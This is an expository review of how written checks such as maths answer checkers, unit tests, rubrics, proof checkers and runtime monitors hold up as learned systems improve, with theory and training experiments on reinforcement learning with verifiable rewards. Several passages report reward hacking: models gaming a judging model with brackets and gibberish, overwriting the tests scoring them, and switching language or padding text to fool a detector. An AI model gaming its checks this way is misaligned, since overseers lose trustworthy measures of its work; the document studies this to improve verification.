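# How well expert-written verifiers and rule-based safety checks hold up against learned systems

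## What written checks are and how they can lose value

A written check is a procedure for accepting, rejecting or scoring a system's outputs using criteria that people wrote down. Answer keys, software tests, marking schemes and flight limits are all written checks. In machine learning, the usual word is "verifier". Engineers, researchers and clinicians now apply such checks to learned systems, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or rewards rather than from hand-written rules. Learned systems improve quickly, but a check stays the same until someone revises it. Whether it keeps working depends on what it tests, what people use it for and what the system can do to it.

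### Four checks at work

A maths answer checker is a program that extracts the final answer from a model's text, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. The comparison relies on many manually written rules about which expressions are equivalent. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give examples of equivalent answers that such rules miss. The angles 0.5π and 90° are equal, as are the times 3 hours and 180 minutes, but a checker may reject one form when the answer key contains the other. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), Xin found that Math-Verify, a widely used checking library, accepts ½ but rejects it when a full stop follows. Another checker in the same audit tolerates a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it passes 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000.

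A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, uses such tests to judge code. Problem 58 is to write a function that returns the elements common to two lists, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's version sorted the elements but then turned the list into a set, a data structure that does not preserve order. The code passed every original test but failed on an input that Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) added in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, in which both lists were 6, 8, 1. They generated enough new tests to raise the average per problem from fewer than ten to 764.

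Open-ended advice has no answer key, so experts write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) did this in *PanCanBench* for 282 questions that patients and caregivers had sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. Two oncology fellows (doctors in specialist training) independently wrote criteria for each question, AI models polished and merged the two lists, and a third fellow settled the final version. An answer earns full points or none on each criterion and loses points for misleading content. OpenAI's o3 got the highest score, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than other models in the GPT family. An answer can score well despite such errors because a rubric can hardly list every false statement an answer might contain.

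The simplest written check for an aircraft is a minimum height above the ground. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such a system combines a runtime monitor, which tracks the aircraft and blocks or overrides unsafe commands, with a fallback controller, which is simple and well tested and takes over when the monitor intervenes. The paper gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. An aircraft can likewise be above its minimum height but unable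 to pull up in time, so the monitor needs to check whether the aircraft can still recover.

### Errors and how to count them

The specification states what the system is supposed to do, and a check tests only part of it. The specification for problem 58 covers every pair of lists, but the tests cover only a handful. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which is checking whether those requirements meet the user's needs. A written check can work well for verification but have little bearing on validation.

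A check makes a false acceptance when it passes an output that is wrong or unsafe, and a false rejection when it fails one that is right or safe. Whether a verdict counts as an error depends on the specification. If the specification requires only the right final answer, the check should pass a correct number that a model reached by faulty steps. If the specification also requires valid reasoning, passing that answer is a false acceptance. Gupta and Joshi (2026) make this point in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors.

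Suppose a checker marks 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right:

| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 516 | 84 (false rejections) | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 4 (false acceptances) | 396 | 400 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here 516 out of 520, or 99%. Recall is the share of correct outputs that the check accepts, here 516 out of 600, or 86%. The counts are invented, but the percentages are close to what Huang and colleagues measured for rule-based maths checkers.

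Precision also depends on the system under test. If the same checker, with the same error rates, grades 1,000 answers from a weaker system that gets only 100 right, it accepts 86 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and its precision falls to about 90%. A precision figure from one system therefore has to be recalculated for another, and that calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same, but they often change.

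Some checks return no verdict because the program crashes or runs out of time. Xin argues for reporting these cases separately, since a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise appear never to accept one. *Veritas* (2026) describes software that uses a language model to write checks for agent tasks. In its tests on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the rival tool with the best verdicts ranked near the bottom because its checks returned none for a third of the candidate solutions.

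Whether a check wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects tends to depend on what it compares. Answer checkers match an output against one reference form, so their errors are mostly rejections of correct answers written in another form. Unit tests cover only a sample of a program's behaviour, so wrong code can pass if its errors fall outside that sample.

### Measuring, gating and training

People use checks in three ways, and the same error costs something different in each.

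One use of written checks is to measure a system, as when a benchmark reports the share of problems a model solves. Errors in the checks make that score inaccurate. When Liu and colleagues used the larger test suite, pass rates on HumanEval fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many attempts the score allowed, and two open models that had ranked no better than ChatGPT moved ahead of it. Inaccurate scores could mislead someone choosing between models, but they don't change the models themselves.

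Another is to gate outputs, letting through only those that pass the check, as the aircraft monitor does. A false acceptance can then kill someone, and a false rejection reduces performance, because the fallback controller interrupts a safe manoeuvre. The monitor treats the main controller as a black box. Hobbs and colleagues argue that verifying safety therefore does not get harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the controller. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft moves, and it lapses where the real aircraft departs significantly from that model.

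Developers can also use checks to train a system. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes several responses to each problem, and each response earns a reward of one if it passes the check and zero if it fails. Training then makes responses that score above the average for their problem more likely and the others less likely. Over many rounds, this amplifies whatever the check accepts, including incorrect responses that pass, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

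A check's errors are most likely to be exploited in training, which rewards a model for finding them even though nobody intends it to. If one test in a hundred is flawed, a benchmark score will be slightly off. But if a model in training stumbles on that flaw, the reward makes it repeat the trick more often, and the flaw can come to account for much of what the check accepts. In their review, Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which occur regardless of what the response looks like, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A false acceptance is exploitable if the model can learn to produce it. They conclude that exploitable errors do more harm than random ones, sometimes even when they are rare at the start.

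In practice, these uses overlap. Xin notes that the same maths checkers supply both training rewards and published benchmark scores, so a checker's mistake can shape a model's behaviour and then be missed in evaluation. A gate also faces some of the same pressure as a training reward if the system is allowed to keep trying until something passes.

### Five ways a check loses value

A check can stop distinguishing between systems because they all pass it, even though each verdict may still be correct. Zhao and colleagues cite results in which leading models score above 92% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination. A check that every response passes also loses its use in training, because the model learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward. A check used as a gate, such as an altitude limit, is still worth having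 when every controller passes it, because one may later fail.

Better systems may also give correct answers that the check's author did not foresee. Huang and colleagues found that the recall of rule-based checkers fell as the models that wrote the answers got stronger. They attribute this to complex problems, which only the stronger models solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. The check then penalises a system for the improvement it was supposed to detect. Some of this loss is hard to avoid, because an author writes rules for the answers that come to mind.

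The system may exploit the check's errors to score well in a way the check's author did not intend, which is called reward hacking or specification gaming. Written checks are vulnerable to this when they test only something that accompanies the right behaviour. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asks models to work out general rules but checks only the labels those rules produce. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels one by one instead of working out the rule. Reward hacking is harder to notice than a false rejection because the score can rise while the quality of the work stays the same or falls.

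A written check can lose value even when its accuracy stays the same, if a judging model becomes better at the same task. A judging model is a language model that decides whether another model's output is acceptable, and it can recognise that 3 hours and 180 minutes are the same without a written rule. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a strong judging model matters most in training when the answers are hard to verify. However, higher accuracy on a fixed set of answers is not enough reason to switch. Huang and colleagues trained a judging model to be more accurate on such a set than it had been before, but the model being trained against it then learned to get its answers accepted by writing a single bracket or gibberish. Checks written by models can also make the opposite mistake from those written by people. On Terminal-Bench, *Veritas* found that model-written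 checks mainly rejected correct solutions, while the official ones more often accepted wrong ones.

Finally, the system may gain access to the check itself. An agent that writes code can often edit files, and these may include the tests. Gupta and Joshi list such access as a separate source of error in training, alongside wrong reference answers, faulty answer extraction and faults in the checker itself. They review experiments in which models overwrote the program that was scoring them. More careful criteria do not prevent this, because the criteria no longer determine the score. The remedy is to isolate the check from the system, which depends more on computer security than on expertise in the subject.

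### Sutton's two essays

The question of how long human-written standards can serve a learning machine goes back to Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. His *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) proposed that a machine can learn and maintain only as much knowledge as it can check itself. Otherwise people must find and correct the errors, and the system can grow no larger than they can monitor and understand. Sutton summarized this as "Never program anything bigger than your head". His example of partial success was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It verified each move by searching through the positions that would follow, but people supplied its method of scoring those positions, which it could not assess. The backgammon program TD-Gammon, by contrast, improved its own scoring.

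Verification of this kind takes a lot of work. In a note dated one day earlier, Sutton (2001) observed that "there is a book on the table" is easy to say, but even a small part of its verification, such as what one would see and feel on picking up the book, is very complex to express. The effort varies greatly between tasks. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* notes that anyone with the answer key can check an answer to a competition maths problem at once, because someone did the work in advance, whereas a claim that a new diet is healthy takes a moment to make and years to test. Written checks are common where people can do that advance work easily.

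In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding into their programs, which helped at first and then stopped helping, and methods that relied on large amounts of search and learning overtook those programs.

The two essays have different implications for written checks. If verification limits what a system can learn, a dependable check becomes more valuable as search and learning grow stronger, because they need it to select which results to keep. But an expert-written check also encodes human understanding, which by the 2019 essay's argument should help at first and later hinder progress. That essay concerns knowledge that people put into agents, and Sutton does not say whether its lesson extends to the standards by which people judge them. Chess suggests that it extends to some. The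 rule that defines checkmate is as good as it ever was, but Sutton already regarded Deep Blue's human-tuned scoring of positions as a weakness in 2001. An answer key resembles the checkmate rule, while a clinician's rubric is closer to the scoring of positions because it records an expert's judgement of what good advice looks like. Experts differ in such judgements. Two oncology fellows who graded the same answers for Zhao and colleagues reached an agreement of only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

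### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence settles which checks last. Mathematical theory can show that a guarantee holds however capable the system becomes, but only under stated assumptions, which still have to be tested in practice. Training experiments can establish cause, because a researcher can change the check while holding everything else fixed. So far, these experiments cover a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and the models rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. Comparisons across existing models can include much stronger systems, but those systems differ in many ways besides capability.

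Audits of benchmarks give error rates for checks in real use, but they usually examine a fixed set of outputs, and a system in training comes to produce outputs unlike those in the set. Case histories cover decades, long enough to show a method of checking come into use and sometimes decline, but there are few of them and each field has its own peculiarities.

Evidence from aviation, driving and medicine shows how much harm errors do once outputs are used in the real world. The worst errors are too rare to count in testing. Commercial aviation, for example, treats a failure as extremely improbable only if it happens about once in a billion flight hours or less, and no test programme can fly that many hours. Standards for validating checks use argument and analysis to make up for some of the missing test evidence. They set out what engineers and regulators require before relying on a check,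 but only experience with the checks can show whether those requirements are enough.

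## Theory: which guarantees survive a stronger system

If a system improves while a check's error rates stay fixed, the outputs the check accepts are more likely to be correct. Repeated attempts and training can undo that advantage, because both select for whatever the check accepts, including outputs it accepts by mistake. Sound proof checkers and runtime monitors offer guarantees that hold however capable the system is, but those guarantees depend on assumptions about the check's surroundings.

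### Fixed error rates

Let p be a system's solve rate, meaning the share of its outputs that are right. Let a be the check's false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs it passes, and r its false-rejection rate, the share of right outputs it fails. Among all outputs, a share p(1 − r) is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)a is wrong and accepted. So

precision = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a)

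The table works this out for a check that rejects 14% of right outputs.

| Solve rate | Precision if a = 1% | Precision if a = 20% | Share of rejected outputs that are right, if a = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81.9% | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 98.9% | 81.1% | 12.4% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 72.9% |

When a system is right half the time, a check that passes a fifth of its wrong outputs is about as precise as a much stricter check on a system that is right one time in twenty. Rejections become less reliable as the system improves. When the system is right 95% of the time, nearly three-quarters of the outputs the check rejects are right, so someone who studies them for the system's remaining faults will mostly find the check's errors. Even a perfect system would score only 86%.

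### Trying until something passes

Suppose a task is beyond a system, so every attempt is wrong, but each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing the check. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attempts must differ for this to happen. Most written checks give the same verdict on the same answer every time, so repeating one wrong answer 100 times doesn't raise the chance of passing.

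On a task the system can sometimes solve, more attempts raise the chance that some answer passes the check without raising the chance that a passing answer is right. The attempts are independent, so the precision formula gives the same figure for the hundredth as for the first. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude that a weaker model often cannot match a stronger one by making more attempts, even with unlimited computing power. This happens whenever the weaker model's accepted answers are right less often than a single unchecked answer from the stronger model. The researchers tested this by checking programs with HumanEval's original tests, then using the larger suite from Liu and colleagues to see which accepted programs were right. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. The formula predicts this pattern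 even if the tests have the same false-acceptance rate for every model.

Real sets of tasks mix easy and hard ones, which makes repeated attempts riskier. The paper models this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. About 58% of the tasks were easy for it. It solved those 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. In this calculation, the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program accepted on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time. This falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third, because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. If a wrong program that passes does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should give up after two attempts, even if computing is free.

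Stroebl and colleagues also measured the best number of attempts directly. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they tested. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all. The models are now old, and current ones would solve most of the same problems easily, but the argument applies to any model on tasks that are hard for it.

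### Goodhart's law

Each error rate is an average over the outputs a system produces, so the rates treated as fixed so far can change when training changes those outputs. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

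In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise that raises the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If the goal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an output that scores four points above the mean is, on average, only two points above the mean on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this loss as unavoidable for any inexact measure. The loss is fairly mild, because the chosen output is still better than average.

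Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting on a measure leads to cases where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low at speeds above those it was designed for. Similarly, programmers choose unit test inputs to catch ordinary mistakes, so a program that simply stores the expected outputs can pass the tests.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing the goal, as a teacher does by altering students' marks. In adversarial Goodhart, the measure stops tracking the goal because of another agent pursuing its own goals. The standard example, which may not be true, is that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. An AI agent that overwrites its own tests combines the two. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models optimised against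 a learned reward, says the adversarial kind was unlikely to appear in its experiments because the models were too weak. It cautions that its formulas might fail for models strong enough to manipulate the measure.

The damage from optimising a measure depends on how often there are very large gaps between the measure and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the distribution of gaps determines which form applies, and that long tails favour harm. When a check gives full marks to a worthless output, the gap is as large as the check's scale allows.

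### When two rewards rank behaviour differently

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is possible for a system to improve on a substitute reward while getting worse on the true one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and V(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. Two rewards are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

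V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

In other words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth one point. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, although cleaning those two is worth twice as much. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, none of the eight possible choices of rooms earns more than another that is truly worth more, so it can be safe to leave something out of a reward.

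This safety disappears when policies can be random. Suppose the owner still rewards only cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and one robot cleans all three rooms 40% of the time and otherwise does nothing. On average, its work is worth 1.2 points and earns 0.8. Another robot always cleans just the attic. Its work is worth one point and earns one, so it earns more than the first robot for less valuable work.

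The paper's main theorem generalises this to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It requires the set of policies to contain an open set, which means roughly that some policy in the set stays in it when its action probabilities all shift slightly in any direction. Under these conditions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This still holds when the set is limited to policies that come close to the maximum reward, because these also contain an open set. If the set of policies is finite, however, there is always some unhackable substitute reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true one.

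Language models sample their words at random, so the harsher result applies to them. Accepting a single wrong answer is enough to make a check hackable, which means nearly every written check is hackable by this definition. If a model always gives a wrong answer that the check accepts, it scores 1 on the check but has a true score of 0. It therefore ranks above a model that gives a right, accepted answer half the time and fails otherwise, which scores 0.5 on both.

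That makes the definition too strict to separate good checks from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. The definition also counts behaviour that earns little of the substitute reward but is truly valuable, which a system is unlikely to find in training. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change, as they point out.

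*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition of reward hacking. The substitute reward must correlate with the true reward in the situations that a base policy meets, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the substitute produces a policy that does worse on the true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it less strict. Under this definition, an imperfect check can count as safe for training if the model ends up no worse on the true reward than it began.

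### Random errors and the factor J

Neither definition predicts what training will do with a particular check. For random errors, a simple calculation does. A right answer earns an average reward of 1 − r and a wrong answer earns a. RLVR compares each response with the average for its problem, so any reward that right and wrong answers share cancels out. What remains is the difference between them:

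J = 1 − a − r

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how fast the solve rate on a problem changes in an idealised version of this training:

dp/dt = η J p²(1 − p)² / σ

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is above zero the model improves, at zero it drifts, and below zero wrong answers come to dominate. Learning also stops when p is zero, so even a perfect check cannot train a model to solve a problem it never answers correctly.

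A check with a = 1% and r = 14% has a J of 0.85, and raising a to 20% lowers J only to 0.66. In theory, both checks lead to the same final accuracy, but the noisier one takes longer. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect check. Rad and colleagues confirmed the change of direction at J = 0 by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. The prediction of equal final accuracy is less robust. Gupta and Joshi point out that developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and the final accuracy then depends on J.

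The calculation fails when the checker's errors depend on what the model writes. Suppose one wrong answer in a hundred contains a phrase that always makes the checker accept, and all other wrong answers fail. At first, a is 1% and J is 0.85. But an answer with the phrase always earns a reward of 1, while right answers earn 0.86 on average. If the model writes the phrase often enough for training to pick it up, training will favour using the phrase over solving the problem. Once every remaining wrong answer contains the phrase, a is 100% and J is −0.14. If false rejections also depend on wording, the model may learn to phrase its right answers so that the checker accepts them, but they would then only earn the same reward as wrong answers with the phrase.

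Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for such learnable errors the largest gap in the field. But some errors in real test suites are harmless on average. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that training did not amplify them when J was positive. In one run, however, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on certain tasks.

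### Proof checkers

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must either be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. A proof checker tests each step. If the axioms are true and the rules never lead from true statements to a false one, then every step is true, including the last. Logicians call a system with this property sound.

That argument does not depend on who wrote the proof. A stronger system can write longer and stranger proofs, but it cannot write an accepted proof of a false statement, because no such proof exists. In the notation above, a is zero. Precision is therefore 100% for any system that ever succeeds, and a hundred attempts to prove a false statement carry no more risk than one. J equals 1 − r, which stays positive as long as the checker accepts some valid proofs.

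Stroebl and colleagues use the term "oracle verifier" for a checker that never accepts an invalid proof. It may still reject a valid proof, for instance by running out of time, but the system can try again. Retrying fails only if the checker rejects every valid proof the system can produce. Unlike unit tests, a proof that a program meets its specification covers every input.

A proof checker can have bugs even if the logic it applies is sound. A bug that lets one invalid step through may make any statement provable. Ordinary users might never come across the bug, but a system that searches millions of proofs for one that passes is more likely to find it.

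### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor's guarantee depends on a safe set, a collection of states from which the fallback controller can always prevent an accident. Hobbs and colleagues require this set to be forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set stays in it under the fallback controller. The monitor lets a command through only if the next state will also be in the set. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over and keeps the system there. A system that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it. As with the proof checker, the argument holds whatever the main controller does.

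Engineers can calculate such a set for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. Suppose the car is moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the brakes respond after half a second, and the car then slows by 5 metres per second every second. It travels 10 metres before the brakes act and 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, or 50 metres altogether. At that speed, the safe set contains every position at least 50 metres from the obstacle, and the monitor must command braking no later than 50 metres from it. The calculation for following another car safely is more complicated because both cars may brake.

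On a wet road the same car might slow by only 3 metres per second every second. Its braking distance rises to 66.7 metres and its total stopping distance to 76.7 metres. If the monitor is still set for dry-road braking and acts at 50 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 12.6 metres per second, or 46 km/h. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about braking is false on the wet road.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest handling such differences with a model that covers a range of possible behaviour. If the monitor always uses the weaker braking figure, it protects the car on both roads, but on a dry road it steps in 26.7 metres earlier than necessary. With a larger safe set, the monitor interrupts the main controller less often, so engineers want the set to be as large as possible. Its exact boundary can be difficult to work out for a complicated machine. Engineers can instead define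 the set indirectly, through a fallback they already trust, such as braking as hard as possible.

A more capable main controller does not weaken the argument, but it may rely on the monitor's assumptions more often. If developers train a controller to save time, it can learn to brake as late as the monitor allows and so spend more time near the 50-metre limit, where an error in the assumed braking matters most. A cautious controller that brakes at 100 metres would never expose that error. Perhaps for reasons like this, Hobbs and colleagues see monitors as a way to increase confidence in safety but still expect some confidence in the main controller.

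### What both guarantees depend on

Both guarantees cover only what someone wrote into the specification. Lean is a widely used language for formal proofs, and its kernel is the core program that checks them. As Gupta and Joshi note, the kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. If a statement accidentally assumes something impossible, it has an easy proof that doesn't solve the intended problem, and a strong system may find that proof first. Accepting it is a false acceptance with respect to the intended problem, so the warnings about repeated attempts and training apply to the checker again. Similarly, the car monitor prevents a collision with the obstacle but will let the car drive down the wrong side of the road unless someone has written a rule against that.

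Proofs about software can fail in the same way as the car monitor on a wet road. Unlike a theorem about prime numbers, a proof that a program is safe depends on a correct description of the programming language and the machine that runs it.

Finally, both guarantees assume that the system cannot tamper with the check, because a sound verifier offers no protection if a model can edit its verdict. A runtime monitor must also have final control of the brakes and receive reliable measurements. If it takes its speed and distance from the main controller, it inherits any errors in the controller's estimates, and the car can leave the safe set while the monitor reports that it is inside.

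## Training experiments with answer checkers and unit tests

Theory predicts that random errors in a check slow training down, while errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more harm. Researchers can test this by training the same model twice, changing only the check. They also need a second, more reliable way to mark the answers, because the training reward rises both when a model improves and when it learns to exploit the check.

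### The training loop

RLVR repeats four steps: the model samples a group of answers to a problem (usually four or eight in the experiments below), the check rewards each one, the training program compares the rewards within the group, and it updates the model to favour the above-average answers. A common way of making the comparison, called group relative policy optimization, gives each answer an advantage:

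A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight answers pass, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58.

A wrong answer that passes the check gets the same 1.73 as a right answer that passes, while a right answer that the check rejects gets −0.58, so training makes it less likely. If only one of the eight answers is right and the check rejects it, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. False rejections can therefore do the most harm on hard problems, where right answers are rare.

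### How often maths checkers reject right answers

*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang et al., 2025) provides some of the most detailed measurements of rule-based maths checkers. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and collected answers from four models, which gave 8,000 examples. Two of the models wrote fairly short solutions, and the other two, both from DeepSeek, reasoned at length first. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people also marked 200 of the examples, and their chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4o was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

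The researchers tested three widely used checkers on the answers from the larger DeepSeek model. Every checker had at least 99% precision on every dataset. Average recall was 86% for one checker and 92–93% for the other two. On the hardest dataset, recall ranged from 78% to 88%. All four datasets contain only short answers, and their creators had selected most of them to be easy to check by rule, so the checkers would probably do worse on other problems. Gupta and Joshi report recall of only 35–58% on general-science questions.

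The earlier finding that recall falls as the answering model gets stronger is based on Math-Verify, whose recall averaged about 92% on the two DeepSeek models and was higher on weaker models. The stronger models also wrote in a different style, so the comparison does not separate the effect of ability from that of style.

The same errors distort published scores. Minerva Math is a benchmark commonly marked by rule-based checkers. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.7% on it under a rule-based checker and 39.0% when GPT-4o marked its answers.

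### What false rejections cost in training

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a popular rule-based maths checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these answers were right, and when the researchers read 200 of that group by hand, they found that the models had misjudged only one. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it isn't the rate at which the checker rejects right answers. The most common cause of wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

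They then trained two Qwen models on 5,000 hard problems and had language models mark the answers again. On average, the checker had wrongly rejected about a fifth of the answers. Early in training, the checker found no right answer for half of the problems, compared with 35% in the second marking. So for about 15% of the problems, the model had produced a right answer but learned nothing from it. The gap narrowed later in training.

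The choice of problems may have made these figures worse. The researchers picked problems with low pass rates, and a checker that rejects correct answers lowers the pass rate, so the set may contain many problems that are hard to check rather than hard to solve. By the end of training, about half of the problems had produced at least one false rejection. This running total can only rise, so it is not evidence that the checker got worse as the models improved.

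### Rules first, then a model

Both groups propose the same fix: the rule-based checker marks every answer, and a judging model reconsiders only the rejections. This makes sense because the checker is nearly always right when it accepts an answer, and it saves computing time. Xu and colleagues used a small judging model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised final accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, but the researchers did not report how often it accepted wrong answers.

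Huang and colleagues built their hybrid from Math-Verify and a general reasoning model of the same size. On the fixed set of answers, recall rose from 93% to 96%, while precision fell from 99.5% to 98%. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each check. Its average score on six maths benchmarks was 39.8% before training, 55.1% after training with the rules alone and 58.3% after training with the hybrid. When GPT-4o marked the benchmarks instead, the hybrid's advantage fell from 3.2 points to 2.0. Gupta and Joshi put the gain at 2.3 points, with training taking 25.7% longer.

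The researchers next trained the judging model on about 20,000 examples of correct judgements. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. They put this more accurate model into the hybrid and trained Qwen2.5-7B again. After about 450 rounds, the reward jumped, but GPT-4o's marks on a sample of 1,000 answers at each saved stage of training did not rise with it. Benchmark accuracy fell and the training collapsed. In this run, mentioned earlier, the model learned to submit single brackets and gibberish. The rewards from the rules alone and from the hybrid with the original judging model both stayed close to GPT-4o's marks.

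The study's main results table barely shows the collapse because it lists the best score from each run. The collapsed run's best score was 58.1%, almost the same as the stable hybrid's.

Huang and colleagues also tested judging models with 13 kinds of deliberately bad answers. Extra training made their model easier to fool with some of these, while reducing how often gibberish fooled it from 20.8% to 10.6%. Yet when the judging models were used in training, only the version with extra training was exploited with gibberish. So neither accuracy on a fixed set nor resistance to invented attacks reliably predicted which hybrid would fail. Judging models that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning resisted the main kinds of attack much better, failing about 1% of the time or less.

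Rules miss more right answers outside maths, so judging models are most attractive there. For *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts label one model's answers to 3,989 advanced questions in maths, physics, chemistry and biology. Models trained as judges were the most accurate, reaching 96.5% in chemistry, but tended to reject right answers in unfamiliar forms. General-purpose models recognised more of those forms but were more likely to accept wrong answers, which is the riskier error in training.

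### Adding errors on purpose

Real checkers make several kinds of error at once, which makes it hard to tell what effect each kind has. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, therefore started with a perfect checker and added one kind of error at a time. They trained two models for 500 steps and tested them on 500 new problems. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, so a program could always compute the right answer.

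| Error added to the checker | Accuracy, Qwen3 1.7B | Accuracy, OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
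| Accepts anything containing a certain word linked to computer code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited damage even at a rate of 50%, as the factor J predicts. But slower learning can lower final accuracy when the number of steps is fixed, and OLMo3 finished 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its right answers. Other experiments in Gupta and Joshi's review also show high but uneven tolerance of errors. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although J was still positive.

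When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in certain formats, the models learned to use another format and then improved almost as usual. This happened even when the checker rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3 kept writing in English but added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Such errors can change how a model writes without stopping it from learning, as long as it can find a way to write correct answers that the checker accepts.

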